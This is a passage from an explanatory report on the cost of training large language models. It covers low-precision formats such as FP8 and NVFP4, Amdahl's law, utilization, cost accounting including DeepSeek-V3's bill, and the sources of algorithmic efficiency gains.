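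Suppose 60 is the largest value in the matrix but falls in a different block from the other three activations. The matrix scale is 2,688/60 = 44.8. The largest magnitude in the three activations' block is 1.2, so the block's scale is 0.2, which the chip stores as 0.2 × 44.8 = 8.96, rounded to 9. This converts back to 9/44.8 = 0.2009. With that scale, −1.2 becomes −1.205, which is nearly as accurate as in FP8, but 0.5 becomes 0.402, an error of 20%, and 0.03 becomes 0.

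MXFP4, the 4-bit microscaling format, uses blocks of 32 numbers and power-of-two scales. Rounding a scale up to a power of two can almost double it, in which case the block's largest value lands just above 3 and the codes for 4 and 6 go unused. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), by a team at Nvidia, compared MXFP4 with NVFP4 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 1 trillion tokens. The final loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. NVFP4 takes only slightly more storage, at 4.5 bits per number including block scales, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4.

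### From FP8-LM to DeepSeek-V3

Early FP8 software used 8 bits only inside matrix multiplications. In *FP8-LM*, Peng, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) extended the format to the gradients that chips exchange and to part of the optimizer's memory. They reduced Adam's memory use from the usual 16 bytes per parameter to 6. Some values needed more than 8 bits, because an 8-bit master copy of the weights raised the loss and an 8-bit running average of squared gradients made training diverge.

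Peng and colleagues trained GPT-style models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and one with 175 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens. The loss curves almost overlapped those of BF16 training. Average scores on nine language tasks were slightly lower than with BF16, at 58.0 against 58.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 60.4 against 61.0 for the 13-billion-parameter model.

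The largest model trained 75% faster in FP8 than in BF16, mostly because FP8 freed enough memory to process four sequences at a time instead of one. With one sequence at a time, the speedup was 21%.

Not everyone found these short runs convincing. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in BF16, and *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argued that FP8 schemes of the time were not stable enough to save money. Its evidence included the effort that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had put into custom FP8 software, which it argued would have been unnecessary if existing schemes had been good enough.

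DeepSeek used that software to train DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, report that the company trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out which parts used which format:

| Part of training | Format |
|---|---|
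| All three multiplications in the linear layers | FP8 |
| Activations sent to the experts | FP8 |
| Results returned from the experts | BF16 |
| Embeddings, output layer, expert routing, normalization, attention | BF16 or FP32 |
| Adam's running averages | BF16 |
| Master weights and accumulated gradients | FP32 |

Each activation scale covers 128 channels of one token, and each weight scale covers a 128 × 128 block. DeepSeek also tried square blocks for activations, but training became unstable.

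The recipe also compensates for the H800's limited precision of only about 14 bits when adding FP8 products. In DeepSeek's tests with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore adds the partial sum to a 32-bit total after every 128 products. It applies the block scales at the same time, so the scaling adds little work.

With such small groups, DeepSeek could use E4M3 for gradients too, giving up the wider range of E5M2 for an extra bit of precision. The engineers tested the recipe by training two other models, the larger similar to the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V2, on about 1 trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, a difference they considered normal variation between training runs.

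### What large runs of 2025 and 2026 use

Nvidia has begun pretraining its own large models in 4-bit floating point. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) announced NVFP4 training for the two larger models in that family. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, pretrained on 25 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, this pretraining took about 1.8×10^24 FLOP. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes NVFP4 pretraining of a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active.

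DeepSeek has kept its FP8 training framework. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company added 4-bit quantization-aware training only after pretraining, so that the finished model could run with FP4 expert weights. This made the model cheaper to run but did not reduce the cost of pretraining.

All these disclosures come from developers that publish their models' weights. They may not reflect practice at the companies with the most capable models.

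Before these runs, Nvidia tested NVFP4 on a 12-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens. Its recipe had four parts:

- Keep 16% of the linear layers in BF16, mostly near the end of the network.
- Apply a Hadamard transform, with random sign changes, to the inputs of the weight-gradient multiplication to spread out outliers.
- Scale weights in 16 × 16 blocks, so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights.
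- Round gradients stochastically.

Removing any one of the four techniques raised the loss. With all four, the loss stayed within 1% of an FP8 baseline for most of training, but the gap widened to slightly above 1.5% at the end, as the learning rate fell. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model did worse on coding, averaging 56.7% against 59.5%, although the team suspected noise in the test. Switching back to BF16 for the last phase of training reduces the loss gap but makes that phase slower.

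### Speed and quality compared

Nvidia has published a comparison of four training formats on its developer site. Its engineers trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 8B and a similar internal model, on 1 trillion tokens per run. They trained Llama 3 on two datasets and the internal model on one, then scored each trained model on four benchmarks. The last column below averages the 12 scores for each format.

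| Format | Speed per chip (10^12 FLOP/s) | Speedup over BF16 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,165 | – | 62.3 |
| FP8, one scale per matrix | 1,547 | 1.33× | 62.3 |
| MXFP8 | 1,540 | 1.32× | 62.3 |
| NVFP4 | 1,850 | 1.59× | 62.4 |

The averages hardly differ, but these benchmarks cannot detect small losses in quality. On one of them, the NVFP4 version of Llama 3 scored four points higher than the BF16 version, and lower precision is unlikely to have caused that gain. Training loss is more sensitive, and it was slightly higher with NVFP4 in all three comparisons.

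The speedups are well below the peak ratios of 2 for FP8 and 4 for NVFP4. Both fit the formula used earlier for INT8 speedups if about 49% of the BF16 running time moves to the faster arithmetic and conversions take no time. The fit is rough because NVFP4 also saved enough memory to double the number of sequences per step, which contributed to its speed.

Nvidia sells the chips that run these formats, so independent tests matter, and FP8 has several. Chen and colleagues, at the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, pretrained 3-billion-parameter models and found that loss was only 0.1% higher with MXFP8 than with BF16. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports benchmark scores typically within one or two points of BF16 and training up to 22% faster, a smaller gain than Nvidia's 33%.

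The evidence on NVFP4 is thinner. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of up to 7 billion parameters, found a loss gap of 0.94% with Nvidia's recipe and 0.59% with an improved one. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best parts of several recipes. After 1 trillion tokens, the gap to BF16 was just under 1.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and just under 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Nvidia employees wrote this paper with researchers from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Red Hat, so it is only partly independent. Only Nvidia appears to have measured the 1.59-fold speedup.

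Loss gaps of this size can consume much of the speedup. With the exponent of 0.05 from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, a loss 1.5% higher is equivalent to about 26% less compute, a multiplier of 0.74. A gap of 0.25% gives a multiplier of 0.95. Multiplying speed by quality gives a rough measure of the net gain:

| Format and recipe | Speedup | Loss gap | Compute multiplier | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
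| FP8 | 1.32× | 0.25% | 0.95 | 1.26× |
| NVFP4, Nvidia's 2025 recipe | 1.59× | 1.5% | 0.74 | 1.18× |
| NVFP4, combined recipe of 2026 | 1.59× | 0.81% | 0.85 | 1.35× |

The ranking is tentative because the figures come from different models and the combined recipe may run slower than the original. But it suggests that NVFP4's advantage over FP8 is much smaller than the difference in peak speed and depends on keeping the loss gap below about 1%.

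### INT8 against FP8

Block scaling reduces the advantage of floating point over integers at 8 bits, because the numbers within a block of 32 usually differ too little in size to need exponent bits. In tensors that Chen and colleagues took from Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio of signal to rounding noise averaged 40.4 decibels for MXINT8 and 31.5 for MXFP8. MXFP8 has only three mantissa bits, which limit its accuracy however small the blocks are.

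The same researchers converted 12 finished models, with between 0.6 billion and 235 billion parameters, to both formats. MXINT8 stayed closer to the original on all 12. In pretraining, the difference was much smaller:

| Final training loss | BF16 | MXFP8 | MXINT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 2.6727 | 2.6767 | 2.6758 |
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 2.4794 | 2.4821 | 2.4812 |

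A difference of 0.001 gives a developer little reason to choose one format over the other, but Chen and colleagues estimate that MXINT8 circuits use 37% less energy and 21% less chip area than MXFP8 circuits of the same speed.

At 4 bits, floating point works better than integers unless the developer first spreads out the outliers. Chen and colleagues found that NVFP4 beat an integer format with the same block structure on all 12 trained models they tested, but the integer format won on every model once a Hadamard transform had spread out the outliers. They did not pretrain any models in 4 bits, so it is unclear whether this result carries over to training.

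In practice, the available chips largely decide the matter. The table gives peak speed relative to 16-bit arithmetic on the same chip.

| Chip | Type | INT8 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | data centre | 2× | no | no |
| Nvidia H100 and H800 | data centre | 2× | 2× | no |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | data centre | – | 2× | 4× |
| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | data centre | – | 2× | 6× |
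| AMD MI300X | data centre | yes | yes | no |
| Nvidia RTX 3090 | consumer | 4× | no | no |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | consumer | 4× | yes | no |

Nvidia's published comparison of Blackwell's low-precision formats covers only floating point. Nvidia puts the peak NVFP4 speed of a Blackwell Ultra chip at 15×10^15 FLOP/s, three times its FP8 speed. Developers who use these chips therefore have little reason to choose an integer format with similar accuracy.

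### How few bits are enough

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that training with fewer bits is like training a smaller model. They based this on 465 pretraining runs with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and at most 26 billion tokens. If weights, activations and attention all use P bits, the effective number of parameters is

N_eff = N·(1 − e^(−P/γ))³

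where γ is a constant that describes how sensitive the model is to rounding. N_eff then replaces N in the Chinchilla formula.

Kumar and colleagues assumed that the cost of an operation is proportional to P. Halving the number of bits therefore doubles the number of parameters that a given budget can train on a given number of tokens. The best precision maximizes the number of effective parameters per dollar. The table uses γ = 4, an illustrative value that roughly reproduces their conclusions.

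| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Relative cost | Effective share ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 65% | 0.5 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.125 | 0.49 |

The last column peaks at about 7.6 bits, in line with the 7 to 8 bits that Kumar and colleagues found to be optimal. The budget cancels out, so the optimum is the same for small and large runs, but it rises if the developer fixes the model's size and keeps adding data. Kumar and colleagues warned that with fewer than 4 bits, a model would have to be more than four times as large to reach the same loss.

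Later 4-bit results are better than this predicts. If Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter model had lost three-quarters of its effective parameters, the Chinchilla formula, with Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted constants, would predict a loss roughly 5% above the BF16 loss, but the measured gap was 1.5%.

The comparison makes NVFP4 look somewhat better than it is, because Nvidia left attention and about 15% of the network in 16 bits. But Nvidia also rounded gradients, while Kumar and colleagues rounded numbers only in the forward pass. Better scaling and outlier handling probably explain much of the difference. *QuEST* (2025) supports that view. It used an improved rounding method, and its scaling law put the best trade-off at about 4 bits. Training remained stable even with 1-bit weights and activations.

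The warning about long runs has held up better. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that, at low precision, adding training data eventually makes a model worse, though this happens later with larger models and smaller blocks. Agrusa and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with every linear layer in NVFP4. Training diverged after more than 300 billion tokens, and keeping the last 15% of the network in BF16 prevented this.

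They also found that the ranking of recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better early on. Every run in Kumar and colleagues' study was shorter than that. A short experiment that succeeds with 2 or 3 bits is therefore weak evidence about a run of trillions of tokens.

Developers have halved the number of bits twice, from 16 to 8 and from 8 to 4, and can halve it only twice more before each number is a single bit. The relative overhead of storing scales also grows as precision falls. An 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers adds 12.5% to the storage of 4-bit numbers and 25% to that of 2-bit numbers.

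The speed gains shrink as well. If 49% of the running time benefits, as in the fit to Nvidia's measurements, arithmetic at four times the BF16 speed makes training 1.58 times as fast. Arithmetic at eight times the BF16 speed would make it only 1.75 times as fast. Even if that arithmetic took no time, training would be less than twice as fast as in BF16 unless developers also sped up attention, communication and the other work that remains in higher precision.

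## From faster arithmetic to a smaller bill

Faster arithmetic reduces the total cost of a model by a smaller percentage than it reduces the time spent on arithmetic, because arithmetic takes up only part of the final training run and that run is only part of the total cost.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job:

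overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the part took, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. The earlier formula for INT8 speedups is the same law with an extra term for conversions.

The illustrative $8.3 million run occupies 10,000 chips for a little over 17 days. If matrix multiplication takes 70% of that time and 8-bit arithmetic doubles its speed, that share shrinks to 35% of the original time while the other 30% stays the same. The run then takes 65% of the original time, a 1.54-fold speedup. The cluster finishes in about 11 days and the cost falls to $5.4 million, compared with $4.2 million if everything had run twice as fast.

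| Share of time in matrix multiplication | Cost at 2× speed | Cost at 4× speed | Cost if it took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $6.2 million | $5.2 million | $4.2 million |
| 60% | $5.8 million | $4.6 million | $3.3 million |
| 70% | $5.4 million | $4.0 million | $2.5 million |
| 80% | $5.0 million | $3.3 million | $1.7 million |
| 90% | $4.6 million | $2.7 million | $0.8 million |

The share of training time spent on matrix multiplication can matter as much as the speedup. Doubling the speed of matrix multiplication when it takes 75% of the time saves as much as quadrupling the speed when it takes 50%.

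Utilization can fall even as a run gets cheaper. The example run started at 40% of the 16-bit peak. After the speedup, it performs the same operations in 65% of the time, so its throughput is 62% of the 16-bit peak but only 31% of the 8-bit peak.

### What fills the rest of the time

Chips spend much of the remaining time exchanging data. No single chip can hold a large model, so developers split it across many. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next group. Some chips sit idle at the start and end of each batch, while the pipeline fills and drains. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each weight matrix and combine their partial results in every layer. Mixture-of-experts models also send tokens back and forth between chips that hold different experts.

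Good software hides much of this communication by sending data while the chips compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a pipeline schedule, DualPipe, that hides most of it and shortens the idle gaps. But hidden communication can still limit a speedup. Amdahl's law misses this limit because it assumes that the parts of a job run one after another. Suppose a training step takes 10 seconds of computation, with 8 seconds of communication hidden behind it. If the computation time halves to 5 seconds, the communication takes longer than the computation, so the step takes 8 seconds and the speedup is 1.25 instead of 2. DeepSeek's engineers expect near-zero communication overhead in larger models only if the ratio of computation to communication stays constant.

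Communicating in formats with fewer bits can restore that ratio. If the chips also exchange 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, communication time falls from 8 seconds to 4, and all of it can overlap with the computation again.

Memory traffic inside each chip shrinks in the same way. When Xi and colleagues kept data in INT8 throughout, the operations between linear layers ran 1.8 times as fast, compared with 1.4 times for the linear layers. Storing numbers in fewer bits also frees memory, which can reduce communication between chips. DeepSeek's engineers cut memory use enough to avoid tensor parallelism, partly by storing data in FP8.

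Suppose memory and network traffic take 20% of the time in the example run and 8-bit data halves that as well. The run then takes 35% + 10% + 10% = 55% of the original time and costs $4.6 million. This estimate is optimistic, because real recipes keep some of the traffic in 16 bits.

Faster arithmetic barely reduces the time lost to hardware failures. When a chip fails, the run usually stops and resumes from the last saved copy of the model. Cottier and colleagues cite BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, whose cluster of 384 chips had one or two failures a week. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 10,000 would have four to seven a day. If each failure stopped the whole cluster for half an hour, the run would lose 8% to 15% of its time. Newer clusters may fail less often or restart faster.

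### Utilization in large runs

Few developers of recent large models publish their utilization, but the 6ND rule gives an estimate when they disclose parameters, tokens and chip-hours. The table gives such estimates for DeepSeek-V3 and for Apertus-70B, an open model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, contains the figures used for Apertus-70B. BLOOM's developers reported its utilization.

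| Model | Chips | Chip-hours | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Nvidia A100 | 1.16 million | 48% (reported) |
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | Nvidia H800 | 2.66 million | 35% (calculated) |
| Apertus-70B | Nvidia H200 | about 6 million | 29% (calculated) |

The calculated figures are somewhat low because the 6ND rule leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens. DeepSeek-V3's utilization is only about 17% when measured against the H800's FP8 peak. The three figures are not strictly comparable, since some developers may count time lost to failures in their chip-hours and others may not.

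*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a pretraining utilization of 15% to 35% for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Denain and Wu set the range lower than usual because the H800 has the same peak speed as Nvidia's H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips.

Better utilization can save as much as a new number format. Raising it from 30% to 40% cuts the cost of a run by a quarter, about as much as the 1.33-fold speedup that Nvidia measured for FP8 would.

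### Three ways to cost a model

How much money a developer saves by using fewer chip-hours depends on the price it pays for them. Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated training costs in three ways for models published up to the end of 2023.

Their preferred method for frontier models is amortized cost. It charges a run for the value that its hardware loses during training, plus electricity:

hardware cost = value at the start × depreciation rate × chip-hours ÷ 8,760

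The last number in the formula is the hours in a year. The researchers assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as newer chips improve, which corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.32. If a chip and its share of the servers and network are worth $40,000, an hour of use costs about $1.47, and electricity might add 9 cents. At these illustrative prices, the example run costs $6.5 million, compared with $8.3 million if the chips are rented at $2 an hour.

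Rental cost uses a cloud provider's hourly price instead, usually the price for a three-year commitment.

Development cost includes the amortized cost of the final run plus the cost of experiments, failed attempts, later tuning and research staff. It requires much more information to estimate, so the study estimated it for only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. For GPT-4, the study estimated that hardware cost $90 million over the whole of development, and that the final run cost $40 million, including energy.

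| Component | Share of the final run's amortized cost | Share of development cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 44% | included in hardware |
| Other server parts | 29% | included in hardware |
| Network between servers | 17% | included in hardware |
| All hardware | about 90% | 47–65% |
| Energy | 9% | 2–6% |
| Research staff, including equity | not counted | 29–49% |

Faster training lowers every component of the final run's cost, because the run occupies the servers and network for less time and usually uses less energy. Staff costs stay the same unless the whole project finishes sooner.

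The study leaves out the costs of training data and data-centre buildings. Buildings, power and cooling can be expensive. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers make up only 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre.

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. They studied 45 models that each ranked in the top ten for training compute at release. Rental prices gave a similar rate of 2.6-fold. The amortized rate was 2.9-fold when they excluded models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost they had to estimate because Google did not sell them. Epoch AI's newer estimate of 3.5-fold a year covers only language models and starts in 2020.

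The growth rate is more reliable than the cost of any single model. The researchers could check their estimates against real bills for only two models:

| Model | Actual cost of the final run | Amortized estimate | Rental estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | about $1.2 million | under $1 million | $2.0 million |
| OPT-175B | $2.0 million | $0.7 million | $1.5 million |

The amortized estimate was too low for both runs. They were small by frontier standards, so the error could be quite different for a company that owns a huge cluster.

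### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek published an unusually detailed bill for DeepSeek-V3, but it covers only the final training run:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context length | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. Denain and Wu used a range of $1.50 to $3.00 for similar chips, which would put the total between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. According to DeepSeek's report, the total excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

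*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some commentators have doubted DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours themselves. It contrasts them with the 30.84 million hours that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took on better chips, 11 times as many. The difference is less suspicious given that Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times the 37 billion that DeepSeek-V3 uses, and both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

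Two calculations also show that the run could have taken as few as the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported, though they can't prove that it did. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict that a model like DeepSeek-V3 would need about 2.5 million chip-hours. Its predicted cost was only $2.9 million, mainly because it assumed cheaper computation. The 35% utilization calculated above is also plausible for a well-run cluster.

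Treating $5.6 million as the cost of creating the model is the larger error. The $0.53 million figure for MiniMax-M1 could be misread in a similar way. It covers only the reinforcement learning stage, which took three weeks on 512 chips, whereas MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development in the year to September 2025.

DeepSeek's bill also allows a rough estimate of how much money low precision saves. Tests of FP8 elsewhere found speedups of 22% to 33%. If DeepSeek's gain was similar, pretraining in BF16 would have cost between $6.5 million and $7.1 million, so FP8 saved $1.2 million to $1.8 million.

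### How much comes on top of the final run

Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run, with a median of 2.2. The evidence for this range was thin and mostly came from older models. The smaller versions of GPT-3 took 14% as much compute as the main run, which is a minimum because it excludes failures and other experiments. The developers of OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. For BLOOM, smaller models took about 63% of the compute.

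More recent evidence points to a higher multiple. Denain and Wu compared companies' spending on research computing with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, the spending comes from documents the companies filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The OpenAI figures are Epoch AI estimates based on reports of the company's compute expenses.

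| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs | Total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Cottier and colleagues' measure is narrower, counting only the computing used to develop one model, which probably explains part of the difference.

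MiniMax's share is especially uncertain. About 40% of its estimated spending on final runs went to one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%.

If DeepSeek's final runs took a similar share of its research computing, the $5.6 million run would imply a total computing cost of $25 million to $58 million. This estimate is rough, because DeepSeek may have experimented more or less than these companies did, and it excludes salaries.

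Epoch AI has broken down the operating expenses of three companies, using press reports for Anthropic and financial filings for the other two:

| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D computing | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Running models for users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included in staff | 27% | 15% |

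Final runs therefore account for roughly a tenth of MiniMax's total expenses and 7% of Z.ai's. Anthropic has not published a comparable share, although its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how it allocates its computing. The sums are also much larger now. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's entire bill would cover a little over an hour.

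These shares make it possible to calculate how the saving from 8-bit arithmetic affects a whole budget. In the example, it takes $2.9 million off the final run. The table assumes experiments continue at their old speed. Its third row assumes staff make up 40% of the total, and its last row assumes final runs take 10% of R&D computing, which is close to OpenAI's share.

| Costs included | Before | After | Saving |
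|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | $8.3 million | $5.4 million | 35% |
| All computing for the model, at 2.2 times the final run | $18.3 million | $15.4 million | 16% |
| The same computing plus staff | $30.6 million | $27.6 million | 10% |
| All R&D computing, at 10 times the final run | $83.3 million | $80.4 million | 3.5% |

The saving is larger if the developer also uses 8-bit arithmetic for experiments. If the experiments speed up as much as the final run, the combined cost of computing and staff falls by 21% instead of 10%. They will probably speed up less. Denain and Wu point out that research tends to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between experiments, and faster multiplication doesn't shorten the time chips sit idle.

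## Methods and data that need less computation

Over the past decade, better training methods and data have improved training efficiency far more than new number formats have. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace that fall to particular inventions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They revised their figures in November 2026.

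### Testing one improvement at a time

An ablation changes or removes one component of a working system and measures how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues began with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler equivalent. They tested several learning rates for each version, then compared how much compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

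| Newer component | Older or simpler component | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each block | Normalization after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a gated feed-forward block | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
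| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

Multiplying these gains together overstates their combined effect. The researchers built a "retro" transformer with the older activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule. The product of the individual gains was 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one when measured. For the whole change from an LSTM, an older network design, to a modern transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

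Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern design are suited to one another. They compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform even worse than it did in a Model T. The ablation then measures the effect of the mismatch as well as the old part's own weakness.

They took estimates for three other sources of progress from the literature rather than testing them: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, 3-fold for datasets and 1.6-fold for tokenizers. Even with these, the total at small scale is only about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

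### From LSTMs to transformers

Most of the missing factor may come from gains that grow with compute. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and stores the results in a fixed-size memory, so information from an early token has to survive every later update. In a transformer, attention gives each position direct access to all earlier ones. A transformer can also process every position in a training text at once, which uses more of the chips' capacity, but a count of operations doesn't include that benefit.

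Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on the same web text. They fitted a scaling law of the form L = 1.9 + A·C^(−α) to each design:

| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the refinements since 2017 lowered the curve without making it much steeper. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller, which means that its loss falls more slowly as compute grows. Setting the LSTM's loss equal to the modern transformer's and solving for the compute the LSTM needs gives the multiplier:

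m(C) = (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 9.4×10^(−6) × C^0.388

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore raises the transformer's advantage about 2.4-fold.

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Multiplier over an LSTM |
|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6 |
| 10^17 | 37 |
| 10^20 | 540 |
| 10^22 | 3,200 |

The last two rows are extrapolations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP.

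### Rebalancing parameters and data

The second gain that grows with scale needed no new algorithm. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020 that developers spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Gundlach and colleagues express that advice as

N = 3.6×10^(−6) · C^0.73 and D = 4.6×10^4 · C^0.27

For the illustrative run of 6×10^24 FLOP, these formulas give a model of 4.4 trillion parameters trained on 225 billion tokens. This is one token for every 20 parameters, whereas the Chinchilla rule of thumb is 20 tokens for every parameter. By the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a well-balanced run could reach the same loss with 1.6×10^23 FLOP, so rebalancing has a multiplier of about 37. At 10^20 FLOP the multiplier is only 1.2, because the two recommendations nearly agree there.

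Developers did not follow the 2020 advice exactly, so the real saving was probably smaller. For GPT-3's compute, the advice calls for about 510 billion parameters, but OpenAI used 175 billion. The same formula gives a multiplier of about 3 for rebalancing from GPT-3's actual proportions, compared with about 11 for rebalancing from the advised ones.

### How much of the progress two changes explain

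Gundlach and colleagues combined these results at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a frontier run in 2023. They measured each multiplier's share of the total by its logarithm, because multipliers combine by multiplication.

| Change | Multiplier | Share of the log-gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early transformer with Kaplan's proportions | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
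| Changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the reconstructed log-gain. The first multiplier is much lower than the 3,200 in the previous table because that table compares the LSTM with a modern transformer that already has balanced proportions. The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times the reconstructed total, and the researchers suggest that data selection, tokenizers or many small innovations could explain the difference.

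The total is sensitive to its assumptions because it is extrapolated from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The version they presented at ICML 2026 gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure.

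The LSTM baseline is another weak point. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning of the LSTM might narrow the gap. The training sequences were also only 128 tokens long. The 88% share is more robust than the total, because the two changes accounted for most of the log-gain in every variation the researchers tried.

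### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block in a layer with many smaller blocks, or experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score. With the same amount of arithmetic, the model can store far more than a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

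DeepSeek-V3 needs one-eighteenth of the arithmetic of a dense model with the same total number of parameters. Its compute multiplier is much less than 18, because a dense model that large would predict better.

Estimates of the efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts models vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2-fold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies with higher figures. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimated a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. Both found that the gain grows with compute. If they are right, Gundlach and colleagues understated both the total efficiency gain from algorithmic progress and the share of it that depends on scale.

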